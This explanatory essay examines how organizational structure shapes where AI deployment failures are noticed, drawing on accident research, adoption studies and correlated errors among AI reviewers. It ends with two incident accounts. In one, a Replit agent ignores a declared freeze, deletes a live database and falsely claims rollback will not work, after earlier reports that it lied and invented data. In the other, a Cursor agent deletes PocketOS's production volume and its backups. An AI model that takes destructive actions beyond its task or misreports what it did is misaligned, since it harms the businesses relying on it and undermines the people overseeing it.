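# How organizational structure determines where AI deployment failures surface

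## Where a failure begins and where it is noticed

Companies, hospitals and governments use AI systems to draft documents, answer customers and write software, and increasingly to change live systems without a person carrying out each step. When one of these deployments fails, the failure usually starts somewhere specific, such as a careless instruction, a missing check or a decision a manager made a year earlier. Often someone elsewhere discovers it, such as a customer, an engineer on night duty or a judge. Organizational structure, meaning how an organization divides work, grants permissions, draws reporting lines and assigns authority, strongly affects who discovers the failure.

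Long before anyone deployed a language model, accident researchers were studying where failures begin and where they are noticed, mostly in nuclear plants, aviation and spaceflight. Much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

### One fault in a price list

In a hypothetical example, a hardware wholesaler's supplier raises prices by 4 percent, and a pricing analyst asks an AI tool to draft the matching change to the wholesaler's own list of 3,000 items. Forty of those items go to a builder whose contract fixes the price until December, but the contract prices are in a separate file that the tool never received. The analyst skims the draft, which looks clean, and uploads it. Two days later, a support clerk takes a call from the builder's site office about an odd total and files it under billing questions. The week after that, the builder's accountant compares an invoice with the contract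 and writes to complain of overcharging.

The *origin* of a failure is the decision, omission or defect without which it would not have happened, in this case the omission of the contract file. The *first signal* is the earliest observation, by a person or a monitoring tool, that something was wrong, whether or not anyone understood it. Here it was the clerk's note. The *surfacing point* is the place, inside or outside the organization, where someone first recognizes the failure as a failure. Here it was a desk at another company.

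Delays like the week between the clerk's note and the accountant's letter are common. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) reviews research on how organizations miss warnings, with examples from Enron to the Columbia space shuttle, and identifies three obstacles. People fail to see a signal because it does not fit what they believe (an "epistemic blind spot"), they see it and play it down ("risk denial"), or they take it seriously but the organization's structure keeps them from acting on it ("structural impediment"). The clerk had a blind spot because nobody had told the support desk that prices had changed.

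Oversight of the price change could have failed at any of three levels. The *team level* is the people who use or run the AI system day to day, along with their skills, workload and readiness to speak up. The analyst may not have known about the builder's contract, or may not have had time to read 3,000 lines. The *process level* is the steps, permissions, checks and hand-offs between teams that a change or an output passes through. At the wholesaler, nobody in the contracts department saw the new list before it went live. The *governance level* is the executives, boards and oversight bodies who set goals, accept risks and can order a stop. An executive may have cut the time allowed for price updates from a week to a day.

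Where a failure surfaces does not prove which level was at fault. The accountant's letter proves that every check inside the wholesaler missed the error, but not which of those checks had a fair chance of catching it.

### How structure moves the surfacing point

A little arithmetic makes the role of structure visible. The numbers are an illustration; nobody measured them at a real company.

Suppose AI-drafted price changes contain 100 faults in a year. The analyst who requested each draft (the "author") catches 60 percent of them. A colleague who reviews the draft catches half of the remaining 40. After publication, an automated monitor that looks for odd prices and orders catches half of the remaining 20, and customers find the last 10.

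Now suppose the company drops the review to save time. The author still catches 60 faults, but 40 go live instead of 20. The monitor catches 20 of those, and customers find the other 20. Dropping the review has doubled the number of faults that surface outside the company, even though the tool and the analyst are no worse.

Suppose instead that the company keeps the review and quadruples its output. There are 400 faults, and the author catches 240 of them. The reviewer has the same hours for four times the material and now catches only 20 percent of the remaining 160, which is 32. The monitor finds 64 of the other 128, and customers find the remaining 64.

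| Situation | Faults | Author | Reviewer | Monitor | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All checks in place | 100 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| No review | 100 | 60 | none | 20 | 20 |
| Four times the faults, review catches 20% | 400 | 240 | 32 | 64 | 64 |

In the last row, customers meet 64 faults, more than six times as many as before. Higher volume alone would have brought them 40, and the reviewer's tiredness accounts for the other 24. A manager who counts only the faults caught in review could easily miss this, because that number rose from 20 to 32 and makes the review step look more effective.

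### Checks that share a blind spot

Multiplying catch rates like this works on one condition, which real organizations often break. "Review catches half" has to mean half of the faults that the author has already missed. Those faults are probably harder than average, and a reviewer who catches half of a random sample may catch far fewer of them. In symbols, for checks A and B:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

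Suppose two checks each catch 60 of 100 faults on their own. If their misses are independent, the pair lets through 40 percent of 40 percent, or 16 faults. If both miss the same 40, the second check adds expense and a feeling of safety but catches nothing more. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI code review, applies this to a model that reviews code written by another model from the same family. The two learned from the same data and tend to miss the same faults, so their joint miss rate is close to that of either one alone.

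In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran eleven AI reviewers on them. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. If their misses had been independent, about 0.015 errors would be expected to get past all eleven, but seven did. In all seven cases, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. The count of seven is uncertain, because Litvak spot-checked the scoring instead of verifying every match by hand, and the models date from the first half of 2026. The type of error is the more useful finding, because the wholesaler's fault was also an omission. No line of the new price list looked wrong, but a file was missing.

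Using a different model as the second reviewer helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), AI reviewers looked for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The benefit may also shrink as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which compared 15 open-weight models from five families, found that mixing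 families lowered the correlation of errors but did not eliminate cases where both models accept a false claim and reject the true one, which comparing their answers cannot reveal because the models agree.

A second model that reads only the draft price list is therefore a weak check for the wholesaler. A simple script that compared the new list with the contract file would have caught the fault, because it would have used information that the author lacked.

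### Why an organization's checks fail together

Human checks share blind spots too, and three older ideas help to explain how an organization builds them in.

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, distinguished two kinds of cause. *Active failures* are the slips and rule violations of people in direct contact with a system. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that do no harm until another event triggers them. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, called them "resident pathogens" and traced them to decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and top management, which may have been sensible. They cause harm by creating conditions that provoke mistakes, such as time pressure and understaffing, and by leaving long-lasting holes in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. Reason compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when holes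 in many slices line up. The wholesaler's separate contract file is a latent condition. It did no harm for years because the analysts who drafted price lists by hand remembered the builder.

Critics find the Swiss cheese model too simple. *Hot cheese*, a paper that proposes a replacement, repeats the complaint that the model gives a static picture of complex systems. That is a little unfair to Reason, who wrote that the holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A more serious limit is that investigators mostly look for latent conditions after an accident, when they know which hole mattered and almost any past decision can look like a latent condition. The definition of an origin has the same weakness, because the analyst's hurry, the separate file and the executive's deadline could each count as the thing without which the overcharging would not have happened.

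Psychologists call the underlying tendency *hindsight bias*. People who know how something turned out judge that outcome to have been more predictable than it was. The effect is well established. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that counted more than 800 articles on it, and notes that safety experts regard it as an obstacle to good accident investigation. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the probability of the actual outcome at about 61 percent in hindsight and about 50 percent in foresight. Participants who first judged in hindsight lowered their estimates from about 59 to 49 percent when told to judge as if in foresight, so asking what people could have known at the time seems worthwhile.

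The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In a chapter of a NASA history volume (2006), Vaughan warns against "the luxuries of retrospection" and reconstructs what the engineers and managers saw at the time. One concept from this work is *structural secrecy*, which Vaughan defines in the chapter as the way organization structure concealed the seriousness of problems from the people responsible for technical oversight. The division of work is enough to keep any one person from seeing the whole risk, even if nobody hides anything.

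*System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) describes a teleconference that 34 people in three locations held about the cold forecast the night before the Challenger launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the booster rockets, recommended against launching below 53°F, and NASA managers attacked their data. Thiokol then left the call for a private discussion, in which four managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, and no one spoke. The people at the two NASA sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch.

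NASA's formal review before each launch had four levels, with critics from different specialties at each. The levels shared a blind spot because all of them, including the top administrators, depended on the project groups for engineering analysis. Each level also fixed the problems it found before passing the file upward, so the original judgment that the risk was acceptable reached the top with more evidence behind it than it had at the start.

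Vaughan calls the flow of information a chronic problem in all organizations, so structural secrecy alone can't explain why only some of them fail. Vaughan later compared NASA with US air traffic control, which was also short of money but stayed safe. Its controllers sit close enough to overhear each other, argue openly across ranks, and have had a legal right to a say in new technology since the 1990s. Comparing two agencies with such different tasks can't prove much, but it points to features that an organization can change.

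*Conway's law* holds that organizations that design systems produce designs which are "copies of the communication structures of these organizations". The programmer Melvin Conway proposed it in a paper that the magazine *Datamation* printed in April 1968. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. Two parts of a system have to fit together, so their designers have to talk, and when they don't talk, the parts tend to have little connection. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* points out that Conway meant any designed system, including a public transport network. At the wholesaler, pricing and contracts are separate departments, so there are two files with no link between them.

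Conway's editors had reason to ask for proof. In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 empirical studies of whether ties between people match the technical dependencies in their work. In the studies of industries and single firms, the pattern was prevalent but not universal. Conway's law also describes how systems are designed rather than how they fail, so the idea that faults gather along the boundaries between teams is a reasonable inference that needs to be checked case by case.

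### When the tool acts

So far the wholesaler's tool has only advised, and a person has uploaded the price list. That step was a check, even if the analyst did it badly. An *agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools, with little or no approval of each one. If an agent drafts and publishes the list by itself, the author's check and the reviewer's check can both disappear. In the illustration, all 100 faults then go live, the monitor catches 50, and customers find the other 50.

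When publishing and copying speed up, a fault can spread further before the next scheduled check. A nightly monitor was good enough when the analyst published once a week and resellers copied the list the next morning. If the agent publishes at noon and resellers copy the list automatically within minutes, hundreds of orders already contain the fault by the time the monitor reports it.

Permissions are less visible. An agent often works through the account of the person who set it up and inherits everything that account can do. The analyst's login may also allow changes to discount rules and customer records. The analyst never touches those out of habit, and the company has come to rely on that restraint without writing it down. The agent has the same access but lacks that habit, which widens the *blast radius*, or how much of a system or how many people a single faulty change can affect.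 It also makes the origin of a failure harder to find, because the log shows the analyst's name.

Song observes that language models produce code, documents and analyses faster than people can review them, and companies have responded by having AI do the reviewing too. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a person was involved. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examined software changes proposed on the code-sharing site GitHub that one AI agent wrote and another reviewed. The study's data covered only the AI reviewers' activity, so it could not establish whether a human had also looked at any given change.

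## Research on how organizations absorb new technology

A hardware wholesaler would probably buy its AI tool instead of building one. The people who know how the model behaves would then work for a different company from the people who know about the builder's contract. Management researchers studied gaps like this in factories, laboratories and hospitals long before language models existed. They mostly wanted to know why some organizations get much more out of the same technology than others, but their answers also bear on who can notice when it goes wrong.

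### Knowing enough to buy well

*Absorptive capacity* is an organization's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that it depends largely on what the organization already knows. They started from research on how individuals learn, including a comparison in which students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning it as their first programming language.

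An organization also has to get knowledge from the person who brings it in to the person who can use it. Often a "gatekeeper" follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues. This works only if the colleagues have enough background to follow the translation, and it works badly when a technology changes fast and nobody can tell in advance which department a piece of news will matter to. In that case, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of people to outside developments. At a wholesaler with one "AI lead", for example, the lead may read in the supplier's release notes that the tool ignores files it cannot open, but not know that this matters to the contracts department, where nobody reads those notes.

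Cohen and Levinthal also thought that colleagues' knowledge should overlap only in part, because with too little overlap they can't talk to each other, and with too much they stop taking in anything from outside. People also need to know who knows what. Cohen and Levinthal expected more trouble when one unit hands a design to another than when the units work on it together.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that a company can buy this capacity along with the product only to a degree, because much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm and people acquire it by working there. A consultant who installs the pricing tool may understand the model perfectly but not know that contract prices are in a separate file. Cohen and Levinthal also describe "lockout", in which a firm that stops learning about a fast-moving field may no longer recognize the developments that would show it needs to start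 again.

Cohen and Levinthal allow that a firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity where outside knowledge takes no special expertise to absorb. AI tools do not fit that exception, because although anyone can type a request into a chatbot, judging the output takes knowledge of both the tool and the work. The larger difficulty in applying their work to AI failures is that they were writing about innovation. They tested statistically whether firms' research spending responds to incentives to learn, not whether firms catch errors.

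Zahra and George (2002), in *Absorptive capacity*, distinguish *potential* capacity, which is acquiring and understanding outside knowledge, from *realized* capacity, which is combining that knowledge with what the firm already does and using it. A firm that evaluates and acquires knowledge will not necessarily exploit it (Jimenez-Barrionuevo, Garcia-Morales and Molina, 2011). The wholesaler could send its analysts on a course where they learn that the tool has access only to the files it receives. That would raise the firm's potential capacity, and an investigator might later conclude that the company "knew" about the problem. But the builder's prices would stay at risk until somebody added the contract file to the upload procedure.

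### The same scanner in two hospitals

Stephen Barley observed the radiology departments of two Massachusetts hospitals before they introduced CT scanners and for nearly nine months afterwards. His 1986 paper became a standard reference for the idea that a machine does not determine how people organize around it. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells the study in detail.

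The hospital that Barley called Suburban hired one radiologist and two technologists who knew CT, and transferred in two technologists who did not. For three weeks the technologists asked questions, the radiologist explained his preferences, and they began to solve problems together. Then five radiologists without CT experience started rotating through the unit. The technologists now knew more about the scanner than the doctors they answered to. They taught the doctors discreetly, offered interpretations of scans, and took the blame for equipment problems. The doctors became anxious and hostile and withdrew to their office, leaving the technologists to make the routine decisions.

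At Urban, the doctors had the knowledge. The hospital recruited an experienced radiologist, added one of its own radiologists who had kept up with the literature, and transferred eight technologists from X-ray and other imaging. The doctors usually gave orders without reasons and sometimes contradicted them. The technologists saw no pattern in the orders and asked about everything, which convinced the doctors that the technologists were not trying to learn. The two groups began to ask each other for help only after the hospital had moved four technologists out and rotated inexperienced radiologists in.

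Barley did not count faults, but what would have happened to them is fairly clear. A Suburban doctor who blamed a technologist for an equipment problem was looking for the cause in the wrong place. Once the doctors had retreated to their office, they no longer saw how the images were made, though they were responsible for the diagnosis. At Urban, a technologist's real warning would have had to compete for the doctors' attention with dozens of routine questions that they had begun to answer with derision.

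In a simulation that Black and colleagues built from Barley's account, a hospital gets the benefits of the scanner fastest when doctors and technologists have a balance of expertise in operating it. Because the model is based on Barley's two hospitals, it explains his observations more than it tests them.

The main challenge to Barley's study is statistical. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, reanalyzed Barley's data with different assumptions, including a curve where Barley had fitted a straight line, and found that the two departments did not decentralize at different rates or pass through different numbers of phases. This undercuts the study's best-known conclusion but not its field observations of who taught, blamed and avoided whom, which are more useful for understanding failures.

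### Sixteen heart surgery teams

In an operating room, the person who first notices signs of trouble may have the least standing to mention them. Amy Edmondson, Richard Bohmer and Gary Pisano studied this in 16 hospitals that were learning a less invasive form of heart surgery. Surgeons normally split the breastbone and clamp the aorta, the body's main artery, from outside. In the new procedure, they work through a small incision between the ribs and block the aorta with a balloon they can't see or feel. An anesthesiologist tracks the balloon by ultrasound as it goes in, and others on the team, including the nurse and the technician who runs the heart-lung machine, check that it stays in place.

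Psych Safety's *Disrupted Routines*, a summary of the 2001 paper, reports that the researchers conducted 165 interviews and ranked the hospitals using clinical data on all 669 operations from their first six months with the technique. They compared the seven most successful hospitals with the seven least successful. During early operations, teams at all seven successful hospitals, but only two of the others, had what the researchers call psychological safety, a shared belief that nobody will suffer for a well-meant question or objection. Surgeons actively coached their teams at all seven successful hospitals and one of the others. Size, resources, academic status, a history of innovation and senior management's support made no visible difference, though the hospitals may have been too similar for any effect to show.

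*Framing for Learning* (Edmondson, 2003) describes four of the hospitals under invented names. Chelsea's surgeon was nationally known and had performed the procedure 60 times elsewhere. He skipped the team's practice run and did not wear the optional head camera, so a nurse could not see a bleeding artery that would have been obvious in an open chest. After four to six operations the team had returned to its usual way of communicating, and the hospital eventually abandoned the technique. The junior surgeon whom Mountain put in charge rehearsed with the full team, discussed how they would have to communicate, kept the same people together for the first 15 operations, and often wore the camera. Mountain became one of the most successful users of the technique. At Decorum, which also abandoned it, a nurse who sensed a problem "might whisper to the anesthesiologist" because people were afraid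 to speak out.

Chelsea's experience suggests that hiring an expert may not be enough to solve a company's AI problem. One person held nearly all of the hospital's expertise. Buyers may also need to allow more time for learning than a supplier forecasts. The company that developed the equipment estimated that teams would need about eight operations to match their usual operating time, but most needed 30 to 40.

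The researchers ran no statistical tests because the study's sample was too small, and they called their ideas speculative. Interviewees also had some idea of how their hospital's attempt was going, and success may itself make a team feel safer. The comparison of hospitals did not show that stable team membership promoted success, although Edmondson's four stories suggest that keeping a team together is valuable.

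### Radiologists and a tool that gives no reasons

Organizations often rely on a person to check what an AI tool produces. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied this kind of checking among 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. They spent more than 500 hours over ten months and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had a neural-network tool that had good published results and gave no explanation for its output. The radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the tool's result, and the two differed most of the time.

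The radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer investigated where the tool's results differed from their own. They zoomed in on the area the tool had marked, changed the contrast, scrolled through neighboring images and looked up older scans. One of them found three marks he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call these "AI interrogation practices".

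The other two departments did not develop them. Breast radiologists each evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day, averaging less than three minutes per case, and usually dismissed the tool's marks after a quick look. Pediatric radiologists used a tool that estimates the maturity of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. Published studies had found that it matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95 percent of test cases. In daily use, its estimate of bone age roughly agreed with the radiologist's in about a third of cases. The two figures measure different things, but a manager who had read only the first would not have expected the second.

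A process chart would show the same two steps in all three departments, an AI result and then a human decision, but people did different things between them. The reason is unclear. The breast radiologists were very short of time, but the lung radiologists were under pressure too. CT scans also offer more to examine than a single X-ray of a hand, and the lung radiologists had come to trust that their tool sometimes found things they had missed.

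The study also does not establish that the lung radiologists made better diagnoses. One breast radiologist called a patient back about a spot the tool had not marked. A week later, a colleague examined new images and judged the spot benign. Following the tool might have spared the patient a second visit, but without long-term health records nobody could say who was right. The same lack of feedback would hide a serious mistake. If a radiologist wrongly dismissed a mark, the error would probably surface months later, when the patient became ill, and perhaps in another department.

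### Why productivity can fall first

Factory surveys cover far more workplaces than hospital fieldwork but give much less detail about what people do. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of manufacturing plants for 2021. They also analyzed a second dataset covering about 55,000 manufacturing firms.

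McElheran and colleagues found that plants that used more AI were at first less productive. An increase of one standard deviation in their index of AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the inputs a plant uses. They also used a second method, meant to separate the effect of AI from the characteristics of the plants that choose it, and estimated a loss of roughly 44 percent. That figure applies only to plants on the margin of adopting AI, and they do not consider it representative.

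Among businesses that survived the initial losses, early adopters grew faster on average. In younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labor productivity between 2017 and 2021. Economists call this pattern of losses followed by larger gains a *J-curve*.

The usual explanation is that a company has to change much more than its technology. It needs digital data, redesigned processes and people with new skills, and it pays for these before they bring in any money. If AI speeds up one stage of production, the next stage may need robots to keep pace. Managers who don't yet trust the new system may keep a parallel line running as a backup. McElheran and colleagues found evidence of some of these adjustments. Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran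 said in an article from MIT Sloan. AcaWiki's *Disrupted Routines*, another summary of the heart surgery paper, uses nearly the same phrase to describe how the unsuccessful surgical teams had seen their new equipment.

The losses were concentrated in older plants, and about half of the loss there can be explained by the plants abandoning management practices that had made them productive. Such practices include regularly reviewing performance figures and searching for the root causes of problems. In a car plant that McElheran and colleagues cite as an example, workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that managers could fix them. These practices help find faults as well as raise output, so a plant that drops them while adjusting to a new system may lose its earliest signs of faults when it most needs them. This is an inference, since the team measured productivity and not undetected faults.

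AI can also benefit one part of a firm while hurting another. Within firms that used AI somewhere, the plants that did not use it had an estimated 40 percent higher labor productivity. Head office could therefore consider the investment a success while the plant that installed the system struggled.

The team has since become more cautious. In the abstract of the paper's April 2025 version, they claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve. They dropped the phrase in the December 2025 revision, and the abstract for a July 2026 conference opens with the revised wording. In a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that 22.8 percent of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021, and that structured management of production significantly predicted adoption. So plants with good routines were more likely to adopt AI, and the older ones among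 them then tended to lose some of those routines. All these data cover AI used for tasks such as predicting demand or inspecting parts, and they predate the spread of language models.

### From adoption to failure

These researchers recorded who made decisions, how well a technique took hold, whether professionals used a tool's results, and how much a factory produced, but they did not set out to measure safety. Research on sepsis prediction tools and Edmondson's study of error reporting come closer to doing so. Performance can improve for a long time while safety gets worse. A wholesaler that drops its review step saves a salary and publishes its prices sooner, so it would do well on most measures of successful adoption until the builder's accountant reported a problem.

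The older studies also concern technology that stays the same while people learn its quirks. Even the radiologists' AI tools did not change during the study, because US vendors need further approval to update a clinical AI system. By contrast, when a company rents a language model, the supplier may replace the model.

With those reservations, the research supports four predictions about AI failures. Publicly known cases can contradict these predictions but can't show how often they hold, because an organization that catches a fault in time has little reason to publicize it.

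When the people who understand an AI tool and the people who understand the work belong to different units or companies, failures will probably surface late, and often outside the organization. Cohen and Levinthal's account of hand-offs and Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy both suggest this. A company that had both kinds of knowledge in one team but still learned of its failure from a customer would be evidence against the prediction.

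The heart surgery study suggests that someone inside an organization will often see trouble well before the organization recognizes it. This gap should appear when the person who notices a problem ranks below the person who decides, and nobody has invited objections. If investigators find no early signal, fear of speaking up was not the problem.

Human review is likely to catch few faults when reviewers lack the time or evidence to question a result, even if procedure requires their approval. If rushed reviewers who see only the tool's output regularly catch serious faults, or if reviewers with ample time and good evidence let them through, the findings from radiology do not apply here.

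Established organizations should be most exposed to failures soon after they introduce a tool or expand what it is allowed to do, especially if they drop an old check, or the staff who performed it, before a replacement works. Young companies are harder to predict. Young manufacturers fared better in the productivity dip, plausibly because they had fewer routines to disrupt. But a young company that never had a second reviewer, while it has no old check to lose, also has no way to catch a fault. If small, young companies turn out to have some of the fastest and most damaging failures, the productivity figures could still be correct but a poor guide to safety.

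## Replit and PocketOS: small companies and their outside suppliers

Two small companies lost live databases to coding agents about nine months apart, and neither had an existing check to remove. At each company, one person owned the business, gave the agent its work and judged the results. Outside suppliers controlled most of the safeguards.

### A freeze that nothing enforced

Jason Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a media and community business for software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app for SaaStr's members on Replit, a platform where an agent writes code from users' plain-language descriptions ("vibe coding"). According to a Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the app, the database and the agent all came from Replit.

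There were signs of trouble for days. Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin had already complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", yet still seemed positive about the agent's ideas and writing at the end of the eighth day. He declared a freeze on all changes. SaaStr counted eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters.

On the ninth day, Lemkin returned to the project and found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles. It is unclear how long the data had been gone.

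The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. He seems to have believed it, although The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes. He got the data back. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it manually, while Fast Company credited Replit.

Lemkin posted about the deletion on Friday, July 18. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, contacted him that morning, according to LatestLY, and two days later publicly called the deletion "unacceptable". Masad also promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. Until then, Replit apps had used a single database for both testing and live data. Replit began to separate the two. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described this change as being in beta. Replit also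 gave the agent access to its internal documentation, improved the rollback function and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. Customers approve any database changes when they publish an update and have seven days to recover a database they removed by mistake. A related weakness lasted longer. Copies of older apps could stay connected to the original app's database until Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026.

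SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin had given the agent an order, but nothing in the software made it obey.

### Nine seconds, then two days

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, gave the fullest account of the failure in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on the social network X.

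On Friday, April 24, 2026, Jer Crane had a Cursor coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which was used for testing. The agent ran into a technical problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

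Crane was watching at his computer. He then started getting texts because systems were going down, he said in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026). It is unclear whether the texts came from customers or monitoring software. Within ten minutes, he had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions in a public post.

The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane had restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. He spent Saturday helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could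 recover the data.

On Sunday, Cooper's team restored the data 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane connected, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. The deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

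Crane recognized the failure within minutes and the repair took half an hour, but about two days passed between the two. The reason for the delay is hard to establish because Crane's accounts differ. He later said that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out", but his earlier post quotes a shocked reply from Cooper to the first alert, then complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. In either case, *escalation* (passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it) worked badly between the two companies, and a public post is an unreliable way to reach the person who knows about the off-site copies.

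Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. After the incident, Railway extended that delay to deletions made through the route the agent had used, and to backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the recovery was apparently complete and that the site's staff had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

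### Four companies and one missing limit

In both cases the agent had more access than its task needed. At PocketOS, four companies could have reduced the danger, but each lacked information that another had. The table is an inference from the published accounts, since nobody has documented what each company assumed about the others.

| Company | What it could control | What it could not easily know |
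|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model) | How readily the model takes drastic steps | Which of a customer's systems are live |
| Cursor (tool) | The agent's standing instructions and when it must ask for approval | What a customer's other suppliers allow |
| Railway (infrastructure) | Whether a deletion takes effect at once | Whether the customer wants the deletion |
| PocketOS (customer) | What access to grant, and whether to keep a separate copy of its data | How its suppliers' safeguards behave in an emergency |

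Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." He was using what he considered the best model available and had written safety rules for the project. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and Railway advertised backups. But a Cursor employee had acknowledged a "critical bug" in one of the tool's protective modes four months earlier, and Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane cites both in his post. A larger company might have employed someone to read such notices before signing up.

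Crane and Railway disagree about who failed to set the limit. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict access to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower options existed, but conceded that the setup process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI". Both sides have something at stake, since Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his post and Cooper was about to promote a Railway product named Guardrails.

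This division of work also helps explain why the failure surfaced at the customer. Railway's systems had carried out a valid request, so Railway's engineers had no error to notice, and only someone at PocketOS could tell that the deletion was a mistake.

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) argues that the worst and least-covered failures of agents arise at boundaries like this one, where a system built for predictable input receives the output of an unpredictable one. Ownership is also unclear, because a harmful action may implicate the model, the author of the instructions, the owner of the tool or the manager who approved its use. Iyer drew these conclusions from a theoretical model of how teams assign responsibility, not from observing real teams. The main result assumes that teams using agents have no named owner for such boundaries. PocketOS fits that assumption,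 but one case can't show how common the problem is.

The AI Incident Database assigns the role of deployer differently in two similar cases. Lemkin and Crane were both customers using a supplier's agent in their own business. The database's *Replit* page lists Replit as both developer and deployer of the agent that deleted Lemkin's data, but its *Jer Crane* page lists Crane as a deployer. Courts have begun to decide when a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, but those decisions do not settle how a small customer and three suppliers should share a loss.

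The remedy came faster in Lemkin's case because one supplier, Replit, controlled the agent, the database and the connection between them. It could start separating test data from live data within days without negotiating with anyone. At PocketOS, Railway could delay deletions but could not change how Cursor's agent behaved.

But relying on one supplier can leave a customer without independent information or records. Lemkin took the word of Replit's agent on whether Replit's database could be recovered. Crane had records at companies uninvolved in the deletion. The rental companies used Stripe, the calendars and the email accounts as an unplanned backup to reconstruct some of their bookings while Railway was still looking for an answer.

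### One person in every role

Lemkin had seen the agent overwrite code and invent data, and he had complete authority to stop, but he carried on. Nobody else had the job of asking whether a tool that ignored instructions should be working near live data. The heart surgery study suggested that warnings don't get through when the person who notices trouble ranks below the person who decides, but that can't explain this case, because Lemkin held both roles.

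Technical expertise was not enough to prevent failure either. SaaStr presented Lemkin's project as a test of building software without a developer, but Aquino describes Crane as an experienced developer.

A second person watching the screen at PocketOS could not have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. Review protects a database only if the change has to wait for the reviewer. A colleague might have helped weeks earlier by asking where the backups were and when anyone had last tried to restore one. A colleague of Lemkin's might have asked whether the test and live versions used the same database. SaaStr wrote afterwards that it had "never thought" they would.

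These cases only partly support the prediction that failures surface late when knowledge of the tool and knowledge of the work belong to different companies. Crane recognized the loss almost at once, because a missing database is hard for a business to overlook. The latent conditions stayed hidden much longer. Until the agents deleted their databases, Lemkin did not know that he had only one, and Crane did not know that his recent backups could disappear along with the data.

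### Ordinary mistakes, with an agent added

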